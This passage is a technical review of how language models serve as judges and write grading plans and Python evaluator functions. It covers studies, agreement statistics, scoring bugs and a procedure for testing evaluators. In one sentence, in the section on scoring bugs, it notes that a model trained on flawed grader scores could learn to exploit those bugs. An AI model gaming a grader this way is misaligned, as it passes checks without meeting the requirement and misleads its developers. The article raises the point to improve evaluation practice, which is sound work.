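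In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) examined more systematically the grading criteria that models write for themselves. Their framework, GER-Eval, has a model write criteria and then score outputs with them. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three open models on dialogue, instruction following, news summaries and biomedical summaries. When the models had only a task description, between 67% and 92% of their distinct criteria matched one that human graders had used. These figures don't measure omissions, so a model that wrote one matching criterion and missed five others would score 100%.

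Anyone who compares the plan with the requirement can see whether a step is missing or unwanted. This check takes a few minutes and can be done before grading any outputs, which is a good reason to write a plan even if it adds little accuracy.

### Do judges follow their own criteria?

A sound plan helps only if the judge applies it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of judge models, cites evidence that these models often use their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. They also mix up criteria, so an answer may score higher on relevance because it is fluent.

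GER-Eval's results suggest that this depends heavily on the task. Siro and colleagues gave the models the criteria that human graders had used and compared the models' scores with the human scores. The rank correlation was between 0.77 and 0.82 for dialogue, depending on the model and prompt, and between −0.09 and 0.30 for biomedical summaries. GPT-4o scored these summaries fairly consistently, but by a different standard from the human graders. Its scores with and without example scores in the prompt had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, but their correlation with human scores was only 0.14 without the examples and 0.30 with them.

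Models also scored outputs using criteria that another model had written. Agreement (where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.40 to 0.81 across the dialogue criteria but stayed below 0.20 for every biomedical one. Words such as "accuracy" and "coverage" evidently didn't make clear what to look for. If a developer replaces the judge model and keeps the plan, the verdicts may change a lot, particularly where grading requires specialist knowledge.

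Checking many criteria at once is another source of error. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small judges that graded medical and scientific answers against specific criteria, either one per call or all in one call. Accuracy, measured as agreement with the majority vote of three stronger models, was lower with a single call in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, also passed more criteria when it graded them together, especially those at the beginning and middle of the list. GPT-OSS-20B was much less affected.

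Separate calls don't always help. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), twelve judges compared responses in seven languages on broad qualities such as relevance and naturalness. When the judges also had to explain their choices, using a separate call for each quality lowered their agreement with people by an average of 3 points on a 0–100 scale. Without explanations, separate calls made almost no difference. The results may conflict because a specific medical criterion can be checked on its own, while naturalness is easier to assess alongside everything else.

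### When the reasoning and the verdict don't match

A judge can also carry out every step and then give a verdict that doesn't follow from them, though this seems fairly rare. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people 390 explanations by judge models, without the instruction or the responses, and asked which verdict each one supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the explanation supported that verdict 87% of the time and the correct one only 2% of the time. In most of the other cases, the readers couldn't tell which verdict it supported.

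This is bad news for anyone hoping to catch errors by reading plan executions. If wrong verdicts usually came with reasoning that pointed the other way, a reader could find them by looking for contradictions. Instead, most come with a coherent argument, and the reader has to go back to the output to find the mistake. (The correct verdicts here are human preferences, with one annotator per comparison, so some "wrong" verdicts may be reasonable.)

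A correct verdict can also rest on bad reasoning, as with the French pub. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes a similar case, in which two explanations correctly rate response A higher than a rival that contains a conversion error. One explanation identifies the error. The other accepts the rival's result as correct and bases its choice mainly on response A's presentation. Training like EvalPlanner's, which rewards only the verdict, would reward both explanations equally.

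According to *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), even the strongest models tested had less than 40% consistency with the reasons people gave. This suggests that agreement on verdicts is weak evidence of agreement on reasons. The models' other reasons were not necessarily wrong, since there can be several good reasons to prefer a response.

The evidence is mixed on whether a judge should reason before giving its verdict, as EvalPlanner does. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that weaker judges became much less consistent when they had to answer without an explanation, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 stayed about as consistent or improved. Zhang and colleagues compared both orders and found that giving the verdict first was the most accurate option in five of eight settings. It also made the explanation more consistent with the verdict in seven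 of eight, which is to be expected, because a model can write its explanation to fit a verdict it has already given. Judges that gave the verdict first also passed more outputs, including more that should have failed, so reasoning first still looks like the better choice for a developer who is mainly worried about false passes.

### Different plans on different runs

A model can write a different plan each time. EvalPlanner's training relies on this, since it samples five plans for every instruction. In grading, the judge may therefore apply different standards to two outputs.

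GER-Eval gives some idea of how much the criteria can change, although it varied the prompt instead of repeating the same one. When the prompt contained only a task description, 92% of the criteria from Mixtral, an open model, matched human ones. This fell to 61% when the prompt also included example inputs, and was 82% when it included good and bad outputs as well. For Llama the figures were 73%, 75% and 94%, so the same prompt changes affected the two models quite differently.

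When many outputs share one requirement, the simplest solution is to write the plan once and reuse it. Suppose one plan in five contains the "French pub" mistake. If the judge writes a new plan for every output, about a fifth of the correct outputs will fail, seemingly at random. If it reuses one plan, there is a 20% chance that all the correct outputs will fail because of this mistake, and otherwise none will. The expected number of errors is the same, but a person can read and correct one plan, which is impractical with a thousand.

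### Elaborate procedures and simple ones

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (April 2026), tested whether more detailed procedures improve grading by comparing five ways of grading single outputs. The simplest used one prompt containing the scoring guide that human experts had used. The other four had a model rewrite the guide in more detail, graded each listed item in a separate call, split the guide into a tree of weighted criteria, or used software to optimise the prompt.

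The outputs were school essays, responses to harmful requests, answers to specialised biology questions and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scoring scale. Lower is better, and a dash means the researchers didn't test that combination.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
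|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' guide in one prompt | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Guide rewritten by a model | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| One call per item | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Tree of weighted criteria | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Optimised prompt | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The simple prompt was the best or practically tied for the best in every column. Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default, and these numbers support that. Their headline result, a 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in errors, is less relevant here because it compares the simple prompt with weaker judge models rather than with the more elaborate methods.

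Some of the large errors probably have little to do with complexity itself. With the rewritten guide, four of the five judges had errors between 43.6% and 43.7% on harmful requests. Different models are unlikely to match that closely by chance, so the guide may have contained a specific fault, such as a badly described scale. In the French pub example, one wrong line in the plan similarly spoiled the grading of every response.

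The study doesn't quite settle whether to use a plan. Every method in the study started from a guide that experts had already written, while EvalPlanner starts from only the user's instruction. A developer who has a good guide should probably give it to the judge unchanged. A developer who has only a short requirement still needs to define what counts as meeting it, and a model can help draft that definition. The study also left out reasoning models. Its judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the smaller versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all well behind the models available by the end of 2026.

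Grading one item at a time helped the weaker judges on the biology questions, which had up to 22 items each. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, and the smaller versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o improved slightly, while the full-sized versions did slightly worse. With only 48 questions, only Haiku's change is clearly larger than chance. On the DNA orders, the same method made all five judges less accurate.

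## Having a model write the grading function

An evaluator function can carry out the same steps as a plan, but its author has to make each step exact enough for a computer to run. For the French pub, that means deciding what counts as an attribute, when to treat two names as the same, and which values to accept.

### A function for the French pub

A simple function finds the attribute[value] pairs in a response and compares their names with the two requested, name and eatType:

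```python
import re

def grade(output):
    pairs = re.findall(r"(\w+)\[(.*?)\]", output)
    names = [name for name, value in pairs]
    return sorted(names) == sorted(["name", "eatType"])
```

The `findall` line finds each word followed by text in square brackets and splits it into a name and a value. The last line sorts both lists of names, so the order of the attributes doesn't matter, and returns True (a pass) only if the lists are identical.

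The function rejects response A, which has four attributes. It also rejects "The name is The Phoenix and the eatType is French pub", which has no brackets and which EvalPlanner's plan would have passed. But it rejects response B too, because the capital N in "Name" doesn't match "name". The judge in Saha and colleagues' example didn't mention the capital and wrote that response B includes the attribute "name".

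Ignoring case in the last line repairs this:

```python
    return sorted(n.lower() for n in names) == ["eattype", "name"]
```

Whether the repair is right depends on how the output is used. If a person reads it, the capital is harmless. If another program looks up the attribute "name" by its exact spelling, "Name" is a real error and the strict version was correct. A judge model can grade the output without addressing this question, but a function has to treat the two spellings as either the same or different.

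The repaired function still has two gaps. It ignores any text outside the attributes, so it would pass response B with a paragraph of analysis in front, although the user wanted only the result. It also never looks at the values. A longer version closes both gaps:

```python
ACCEPTED = {"name": ["the phoenix"], "eattype": ["pub"]}

def grade(output):
    pairs = re.findall(r"(\w+)\[(.*?)\]", output)
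    if ", ".join(f"{n}[{v}]" for n, v in pairs) != output.strip():
        return False
    if sorted(n.lower() for n, v in pairs) != sorted(ACCEPTED):
        return False
    return all(v.lower() in ACCEPTED[n.lower()] for n, v in pairs)
```

The first test rejoins the attributes and checks that they make up the whole output. The last line looks up each value in a list of accepted values. Bold in the table marks a wrong verdict.

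| Output | First version | Ignoring case | With values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Response B | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Response B after a sentence of analysis | Fail | **Pass** | Fail |
| name[Crowne Plaza Hotel], eatType[pub] | **Pass** | **Pass** | Fail |
| name[The Phoenix], eatType[French pub] | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The verdict in the last row is debatable, and whoever writes the function has to decide it. With only "pub" in the list, "French pub" fails. Adding "french pub" would make both pass, while replacing "pub" with "french pub" would repeat EvalPlanner's mistake and fail response B every time. The code can't resolve this ambiguity, but a person can find and change the one line that depends on it.

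This list works for only one restaurant. For a thousand texts, the author would need a thousand lists or a general rule, such as requiring every value to appear in the source text. That rule is a proxy for checking that the value is right. "Pub" and "French pub" would both pass, but so would eatType[Hotel], because the text mentions the Crowne Plaza Hotel.

### Demands that the requirement doesn't make

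The capital N is a small example of a common fault, in which a program enforces something that the requirement leaves open. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often model-written checking programs go wrong. They had 19 models write programs for 222 tasks designed for AI agents, such as changing a customer's order or fixing a software bug. They ran the programs on 4,993 valid and invalid solutions that the models hadn't seen.

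Every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, the programs accepted between 21% and 70% of the valid solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of the invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, and its programs accepted 67% of valid solutions and rejected 95% of invalid ones.

Even the high rejection rates overstate how well the programs grade, because some programs failed every solution to their task, valid or invalid. In the detailed records for nine of the models, these programs produced between 88% and 96% of the false fails.

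Results also depended on the type of task. For some tasks, the program only had to compare the agent's function calls and their arguments with those the task required. This is quite similar to checking name[The Phoenix], and the programs accepted 79% of valid solutions on average. When the programs had to check the resulting state of a simulated shop, bank or set of apps, they accepted only 28%.

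Several of the bugs resemble the ones in the pub function. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program to check a booking cancellation that could read arguments in JSON but not in the ordinary form bookingId='R123', so it marked the benchmark's own reference solution as wrong. Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a program to check a DNA analysis request with an optional argument that defaulted to "insertion". When a valid solution omitted the argument, the program compared an empty string with "insertion" and marked the solution as wrong.

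A third bug came from using keywords to judge meaning. One task involved an order with three office items: a mechanical keyboard, headphones and an office chair. GPT-6 Astra's program recognised office items from a keyword list that didn't include headphones, so it counted two items instead of three and failed all nine valid solutions. The models often tested their programs before submitting them, but sometimes only on solutions that fitted the assumptions already built into the programs, as when the booking program's test supplied its arguments in JSON.

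Grading programs written by different models can make opposite mistakes on the same task. On a task to update a user's profile, GPT-5.6 Sol's program failed all six valid solutions because it couldn't parse the profile. Claude Opus 4.8's program passed all six, but also passed 12 of the 18 invalid ones because it didn't adequately check that the name and email stayed the same. Kimi K3's program passed all six valid solutions and two invalid ones.

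### ExecJudges: programs that grade search results

Most of those tasks have a definite outcome that a program could in principle look up. It is harder to write code that decides whether prose answers a question. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues tried this in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (November 2026) with a method called ExecJudges. ExecJudges grades passages that search engines retrieved for a query, not language model outputs, but the problem is similar.

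The passages come from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised by NIST, the US standards agency. Trained assessors had already graded them by hand. In the Deep Learning (DL) collections, which consist of short passages, the grades run from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for perfectly relevant. ExecJudges reproduces these grades in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 receives the query and NIST's definitions of the grades. It also receives the usual share of each grade, some graded passages from other queries and five ungraded passages from this one.
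2. It writes a Python function that answers four yes/no questions about each passage: whether it is on the subject, contains some answer, contains the exact answer, and is mainly about the query.
3. A fixed formula turns the answers into a grade. A passage gets 0 if it is off the subject, 1 if it is on the subject but has no answer, 3 if it has the exact answer and is mainly about the query, and 2 otherwise.
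4. Opus writes three such programs independently. The final grade is the mean of their grades *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃, rounded down: ⌊(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃)/3⌋.

Opus therefore determines only what counts as evidence for each answer, while the researchers' formula sets the scale. In a separate comparison, programs that returned a single relevant-or-irrelevant label agreed with the assessors much less than programs that used the four questions. Programs that directly assigned a grade from 0 to 3 did about as well as the four-question programs.

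One query was "when was the salvation army founded". One of the programs searches for the organisation's name, then for a sentence that contains both a phrase about founding and the year 1865 or 1878. A passage that gives the founding date as 1865 got 3 from all three programs. Another passage, which mentions 1878 as the year the organisation took its name, got 1, 0 and 1. The mean of 0.67 is rounded down to 0, the same grade the assessor gave. The years in the code are a reference answer, like the one in EvalPlanner's plan, so if a year were wrong, the program would give lower grades to passages with the correct year.

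Rounding down means a passage can get a 3 only if all three programs give it a 3. Agichtein and colleagues chose this rule because single programs tended to grade too high in their early experiments.

### Agreement with the assessors

The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's α. It compares the disagreement actually observed between two sets of grades, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement that random pairing of the same grades would produce, *D*ₑ:

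α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The version used here counts grades of 0 and 3 as a bigger disagreement than grades of 2 and 3. Simple accuracy would be misleading on Robust04, a collection of news articles, because 96.5% of the documents have grade 0.

The table compares the programs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which graded up to 100 passages in each call. In the last two columns, both methods also received 16 graded passages from the query itself.

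| Collection | Programs | Sonnet 5.5 | Programs, 16 labels | Sonnet 5.5, 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL 2019 | .613 | .559 | .756 | .626 |
| DL 2020 | .483 | .496 | .649 | .531 |
| DL 2021 | .653 | .635 | .750 | .713 |
| DL 2022 | .549 | .542 | .702 | .591 |
| DL 2023 | .490 | .538 | .607 | .604 |
| Robust04 | .392 | .482 | .424 | .473 |
| TREC-COVID | .508 | .679 | .626 | .678 |

Agichtein and colleagues correctly conclude that, without labels, the programs agree with NIST as well as Sonnet does on DL 2019 to 2021. However, they developed their prompts on the first two of these collections and changed the method after a pilot on the third. On DL 2019, the programs' lead over Sonnet also shrinks when Sonnet grades one passage per call, and the remaining difference (.613 against .581) could be due to chance.

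The collections kept for testing give a fairer picture of how well the programs grade new material. Sonnet, grading a selection of the documents one at a time, scored somewhat higher than the programs on the short passages of DL 2022 (.577 to .513) and much higher on Robust04 (.500 to .367) and TREC-COVID (.693 to .496). All three differences were statistically significant.

Robust04 contains long articles, and TREC-COVID contains abstracts of scientific papers. The queries in both come with a description of what counts as relevant. One Robust04 query is about whale watching in California. As a proxy for whether an article is about California, the program accepts it only if it names Californian places at least half as often as places elsewhere. A survey of whale watching around the world could fail this test even if it had a useful section on Monterey.

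The rounding rule explains part of the gap. On TREC-COVID, single programs graded too low, and rounding down increased the error. Rounding to the nearest grade would have raised α from .508 to .576 on TREC-COVID and from .392 to .413 on Robust04. Both values are still well below Sonnet's.

Agreement on individual passages also matters less when the goal is to rank whole search systems, because some errors cancel out. On DL 2019 to 2022, rankings from the programs' grades had a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.91 with NIST's rankings. But among the ten best systems on DL 2022, the correlation was only 0.24, so the grades were better at separating good systems from bad ones than at finding the best.

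### Labels, the writer and the price

The 16 labelled passages helped the programs more than they helped Sonnet. They raised the programs' α on every collection, by 0.03 (Robust04) to 0.17 (DL 2020), and put the programs ahead of Sonnet on DL 2019 to 2022. Most of the benefit on the first three collections came from the first four labels, one for each grade. NIST's definitions leave room for interpretation, and a few examples show how the assessors applied them.

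The choice of these examples matters a lot. Agichtein and colleagues took a similar number of passages from each grade, which is possible only if somebody has already graded the collection. Labelling the three passages that ranked highest in a keyword search made almost no difference. In another test, the prompt contained 64 labels per query, but on average fewer than five were for relevant passages. Programs written from these prompts agreed with the assessors less than programs written without any labels. A developer who adds examples to the prompt should therefore include both passing and failing outputs.

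Showing Opus its programs' mistakes on the 16 passages was less useful. After Opus revised the code, the error rate on those passages fell from 9–12% to 3–4%, but α on other passages changed by at most 0.006. Revision may work better when the first draft is weak, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found with several kinds of tasks in *AutoPyVerifier* (2026).

The model that writes the programs also makes a big difference. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from 2025, α fell to .486 on DL 2019, .393 on DL 2020 and .344 on DL 2021. Its programs gave grades that were too low. A single program that Opus wrote to cover all queries was close to useless, with an α between −.09 and .12. Code can do a fair job of recognising passages on one topic, such as the founding of the Salvation Army, but apparently not of recognising relevance in general.

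Writing the three programs cost between $0.17 and $0.49 per query, depending on the collection and on whether the prompt included the 16 labels. Running them costs almost nothing, but the total can still exceed the cost of having a model grade the documents directly. On DL 2019, which has about 200 passages per query, the programs cost $0.18 per query, while grading with Sonnet cost about $0.07. The programs become cheaper once a query has more than about 200 to 350 documents.

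### Missed paraphrases

One DL 2022 query asks what cold bridging is. A passage explains it by describing anything in a wall that isn't insulation as a bridge that heat and cold travel across. The assessor and Sonnet both gave this passage a 2. All the programs gave it 0, because they searched for "cold bridge", "heat bridge" or "thermal bridge" and the passage contains none of these phrases. The programs written with 16 labels made the same mistake.

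If this kind of mistake makes the search for the subject fail, the grading formula gives the passage 0, however good its answer is. The prompt also told Opus to answer "yes" only on explicit evidence, so the programs treat wording they don't recognise as if the information were missing.

Of the passages that the assessors graded 3, the programs graded 26% as 0 on DL 2019 and 28% on DL 2020. Sonnet graded 24% and 17% of them as 0, so at least on DL 2019, most of the problem can't be specific to using code to judge meaning. Some of the assessors' grades may be debatable, or the definitions may not convey how the assessors applied them. The labels reduced the programs' share to 1% on DL 2019 and 8% on DL 2020.

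Four queries in each year accounted for at least 90% of these misses. As with the programs in VerifierBench that rejected everything, the average can be good even when a few functions barely work. Another DL 2022 query was for an example of what a family advocate does. The programs mainly looked for passages that named family or parent advocates and gave low grades to passages about child advocates, which the assessors had accepted.

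Writing several programs doesn't prevent this if they all share the same gap. The three programs for cold bridging agreed perfectly and were all wrong. In the test collections, how much a query's programs disagreed had almost no relation to how well they matched the assessor. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) bases each program on one of ten rubrics to get more variety, but even varied programs can lack the same synonym.

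Dividing the requirement into more checks didn't help either. In one variant of ExecJudges, Opus wrote three to nine criteria for each query and then a function for each criterion, which added text searches that could each miss a paraphrase. These programs did no better than single programs, and on DL 2021 they did worse (.588 versus .632).

Literal matching sometimes has an advantage. For the query "what is the name of a baby nurse", one passage said that the name Fatima means "baby's nurse". This was irrelevant to what the user wanted to know, and the assessor and the programs gave it 0. Sonnet gave it 2, presumably because the wording matched well.

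That example is less typical than the one about cold bridging. On 7,402 passages from DL 2022, the programs were at least two grades off 7.7% of the time, and Sonnet was 5.3% of the time. The programs gave a 0 to 10.6% of the passages that deserved a 2 or 3, while Sonnet gave a 0 to at most 5.8% of them.

The type of query also matters. Agichtein and colleagues compared the programs with a small classifier trained on the same 16 labels. The programs beat the classifier by the most on queries about a named person or thing, such as "who is robert gray", where a relevant passage has to contain the name. The classifier did better when the answer was a number or a comparison, such as the difference between a hotel and a motel. For grading language model outputs, this suggests that code is more likely to work for a requirement like "mentions the Crowne Plaza Hotel" than for one like "explains how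 the two options differ".

### ExecRubrics: turning written criteria into code

A program can't check criteria such as "clarity" or "completeness" by searching for a name or date. In *ExecRubrics* (August 2026), Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein had models translate criteria like these into Python. The model writes one scoring function for each criterion, and the program adds up the scores. Dhole and colleagues tested the programs on pairs of responses, counting a pair as correct if the better response got the higher total.

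The study used three datasets, HealthBench (answers to health questions), ArgQuality (short arguments) and HelpSteer (general responses from AI assistants). Three models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each wrote three versions of the program. One version used plain Python, one could use two popular language-processing libraries, and one had a wider set of tools, such as readability formulas and detectors for medical warning signs.

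| Method | HealthBench | ArgQuality | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written criteria, Qwen3-30B as judge | .52 | .76 | .62 |
| Best of the nine programs | .53 | .91 | .75 |
| Median of the nine programs | .48 | .81 | .65 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge, no criteria | .64 | .90 | .79 |

Dhole and colleagues emphasise that the best programs beat the written criteria on all three datasets, but a different program was best each time, and a developer has to choose one before knowing the results. Claude's program with the wider set of tools came first on ArgQuality with .91, while its counterpart for HealthBench scored .42, worse than guessing. The median program beat the written criteria by 5 points on ArgQuality and 3 on HelpSteer, but fell 4 short on HealthBench. With only 255 pairs, even the best HealthBench score of .53 can't be distinguished from guessing.

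The judge for the written criteria, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, was also much weaker than the models that wrote the programs. It is a fairly small open model from 2025. GPT-5.5, which chose between the responses without any criteria, did far better on every dataset. So the experiment compares code by strong models with judgements by a weaker one, and can't show that code is a better form for the criteria.

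Qwen was also at a disadvantage because it could only answer yes or no to each criterion. Two responses often got the same total, and Dhole and colleagues counted a tie as a wrong answer. Eight of ArgQuality's 94 pairs were ties. Counting half of them as correct, as random guessing would on average, raises the judge's score from about .76 to .80, close to the median program. The programs score arguments out of 140 and should rarely have ties.

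A further test in the paper confirms that the scale matters. When the judges scored each ArgQuality criterion from 1 to 10, Qwen3-30B rose to .81 and the smaller Qwen3-14B rose from .65 to .90, about one pair short of the best of the nine programs. On this evidence, changing the judge's scale can help as much as translating the criteria into code.

Programs built largely on lists of words did surprisingly well on ArgQuality, and length may be part of the reason. The function that GPT-5.5 wrote for cogency (whether the reasons support the conclusion) gives a point to arguments of at least 40 words, and another function gives a point for at least 70. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain the listed words. Comparing these programs with a plain word count would show how much the other rules add.

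### Scoring bugs

Dhole and colleagues themselves report a bug in Claude Sonnet 4.6's function for grading accuracy on HealthBench, which declares a maximum of 20 points but can award only 19. Even a perfect answer to an ordinary health question can't score more than 16, because four of the points are for correctly refusing a harmful request and an answer to a harmless question gets only one of them. This hardly matters when comparing two answers to the same question, but a developer who set the pass mark at 17 would fail every answer to an ordinary question.

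The published code contains other mistakes that change the scores more. The same accuracy function checks for contradictions by testing whether an answer contains both halves of certain pairs, such as "safe" and "dangerous". One of the pairs is "should" and "should not". Any answer that contains "should not" also contains "should", so a warning like "you should not drive after taking this" counts as a possible contradiction and loses 1.5 points. If the answer also says that something is "not recommended", it matches a second pair in the same way, and the consistency score drops from 3 to −1. The function therefore penalises warnings that good health advice may need.

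GPT-5.5's cogency function searches for words such as "as" and "so", which can introduce a reason or a conclusion, but it also matches those letters inside other words. "The city has some parks" contains "as" in "has" and "so" in "some", so the sentence gets credit for a premise, a conclusion and a logical link between them. "Contribute" contains "but" and counts as considering a counterargument. The same bug made "INCORRECT" count as "CORRECT" in Aamir and Bin Adil's program. Elsewhere in the same file, GPT-5.5's code for cautious words such as "may" matches only whole words.

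Another mistake is that Claude's function for context awareness measures the length of the answer instead of the question. The function is supposed to reward an answer that asks for more information when the user's question is short and vague. But if the answer has more than 15 words, the function treats the question as clear and gives two points out of three, whether or not the answer asks for anything. Three paragraphs of guesses in response to "I feel sick, can you help?" would get those two points, while a ten-word answer without a follow-up question can lose them.

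Python reports no error for any of these bugs, and the programs return plausible scores. A model trained on those scores could learn to exploit the bugs. A person can find them by reading the code. The search for "so" is easy to spot, but the length mistake is harder because the line with the wrong variable looks correct until the reader checks what the variable contains.

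## Testing the evaluator before relying on it

The wrong variable in Claude's context awareness function is hard to spot by reading the code, but a single run could expose it. If a developer tests the function on a vague question and a long answer that doesn't ask for more information, it will give two points instead of the expected zero, and the developer will know to recheck the code.

### What a developer can test

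A developer can read a function, run it on made-up outputs and, after an edit, rerun it on every earlier case. If the function is deterministic, one run per case is enough, and comparing the verdicts before and after an edit shows which ones changed. When the pub function started ignoring capitalization, response B changed from a fail to a pass, as intended, but a version of response B with a sentence of analysis in front also changed to a pass, which was a new mistake.

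A written plan is at least as easy to read as generated evaluator code, but the verdict comes from executing the plan, and the execution can differ for every output. A developer therefore has to sample several executions for each kind of output the judge will grade.

Edits to a plan are also harder to test. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, watched 12 practitioners correct a model's scores by asking for changes to its scoring prompt. One wanted a local change, but the model rescored everything. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reworded a judge's prompt without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases in a small test with ten questions. After changing one line of a plan, a developer should retest all the checks, including those the line doesn't mention.

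Testing whether an evaluator captures the requirement takes outputs labelled by someone who works from the requirement and not from the code. Reading or rerunning the evaluator is not enough. Someone who writes a program that searches for "30 June" may test it only on replies containing "30 June", and the program will pass every test even if that search doesn't capture the requirement.

### How well people review generated checks

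People who review code written by a model miss many of its mistakes. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether assertions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false, so it works like a small evaluator function for another program's result. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an assertion. An assertion was incorrect if it rejected at least one valid result, which is a false fail.

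The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were equally confident about both, at around 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Neither programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted who did better.

The biggest gap was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Here `l1` and `l2` are the lists and `ret` is the result:

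```python
# Correct
assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))

# Incorrect
assert ret == sorted([v for v in l1 if v in l2 and ret.count(v) == 1])
```

Of the programmers who saw the correct version, 92% accepted it. Only 10% of those who saw the incorrect version noticed that it was wrong. The error appears when the first list repeats an element that is also in the second. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1], but the incorrect assertion requires [1, 1]. One test with a repeated number would have revealed the error.

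Even the "correct" assertion can give false passes, because it accepts an empty list whatever the inputs are. The study treated this as a separate question of completeness, and the programmers' ratings of completeness correlated only weakly with how many bugs an assertion could catch (rank correlation of 0.18).

Explanations in plain English didn't help. Participants judged about 63% of assertions correctly with no explanation, but 54% with one that left out a condition, and they felt more confident with the incomplete explanation. Models usually supply an explanation with their code, so a developer may do better to test the code before reading it.

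GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make people better at noticing the ones that remain. In a follow-up with ten programmers, those who decided that an assertion was wrong had usually worked through an example that broke it, often to confirm a suspicion. So asking a reviewer to find an output that the function would grade wrongly will probably work better than asking whether the code looks right.

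### A testing procedure

The same procedure works for plans, functions and hybrids:

1. Collect real outputs from every model and every kind of request that the evaluator will grade. Have people label each check separately, without seeing the evaluator's verdicts.
2. Put some of the labelled outputs aside as a final set.
3. For each check, write some near-miss violations, which narrowly break the requirement, and some valid paraphrases, which meet it in unexpected words.
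4. Run the evaluator on everything except the final set. Count false passes and false fails separately for each check, and repeat the runs if a judge model is involved.
5. Fix the evaluator and rerun all the cases, including those it already got right.
6. Run the finished evaluator on the final set and report those error rates. If they lead to another revision, the next test needs a new final set.

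The reply to a customer about a late order, with its refund deadline of 30 June, illustrates the third step. Each sentence below goes into an otherwise fine reply, so only one check is in doubt.

| Check | Near-miss violation | Valid paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Under 150 words | A reply of exactly 150 words | A reply of 149 words |
| Mentions the refund deadline | "Our summer sale ends on 30 June" | "You can claim your money back until the end of June" |
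| Apologises | "There's no need to apologise for asking" | "Please forgive the long wait" |
| Doesn't admit fault | "We forgot to post your parcel" | "The courier's van developed a fault" |

A function that searches for "30 June" and for "sorry" or "apologise" would misjudge all four deadline and apology examples. Finding four failures this clear would take many real replies.

Programmers use the same technique on software tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens the tests that grade bug fixes. If the tests accept a deliberately wrong fix, a model writes an extra test to reject it. If they reject a fix that behaves the same as the correct one, a model loosens the tests that rejected it.

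*Mubric* (2026) applies the idea to written grading criteria. A model adds a specific defect to a reference response, and another call checks that the defect is present and makes the response worse. A judge then scores both versions with the current criteria. If the score doesn't fall enough, a model revises the criteria and the judge scores again. The defect check matters because criteria revised to penalize a change that doesn't break the requirement would fail good outputs. Planted defects can reveal only false passes, so the revised criteria still need testing on valid paraphrases, in case they have become too strict.

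Constructed cases can show that an evaluator has a fault, but not how often the fault matters. An evaluator that misgrades half of the near misses may still do well in practice if near misses are rare, so its error rates have to be measured on real outputs.

### What 92 agreements in 100 can hide

Suppose an evaluator agrees with the human labels on 92 of 100 outputs. Another 100 outputs would probably give a slightly different figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard adjustment that adds roughly two successes and two failures before calculating a 95% interval:

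(92 + 1.92) / (100 + 3.84) ≈ 0.904

0.904 ± 1.96 × √(0.904 × 0.096 / 103.84) ≈ 0.904 ± 0.057

The interval runs from about 85% to 96%, so this test can't show that the evaluator is better than one that agrees on 88 outputs. With 920 agreements in 1,000, the interval would be about 90% to 94%.

Agreement can also hide which kind of error the evaluator makes. If only 10 of the 100 outputs violate the requirement, evaluators that make different kinds of errors can have the same agreement score.

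| Evaluator | Violations it passes (of 10) | Good outputs it fails (of 90) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 8 | 0 | 92% |
| Strict | 0 | 8 | 92% |
| Passes everything | 10 | 0 | 90% |

The lenient evaluator misses 80% of violations, yet its agreement is as high as the strict evaluator's. A program that always returns "pass" has agreement only two points lower.

Ten violations are also too few to say much about the strict evaluator. It made no false passes, but the same calculation gives an interval of 0% to 32% for its false pass rate. An evaluator that misses 5% of violations would catch 60 in a row about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰), so an evaluator must catch about 60 violations without a miss before we can be fairly confident that its false pass rate is below 5%. If one output in ten is a violation, that means labelling about 600 outputs.

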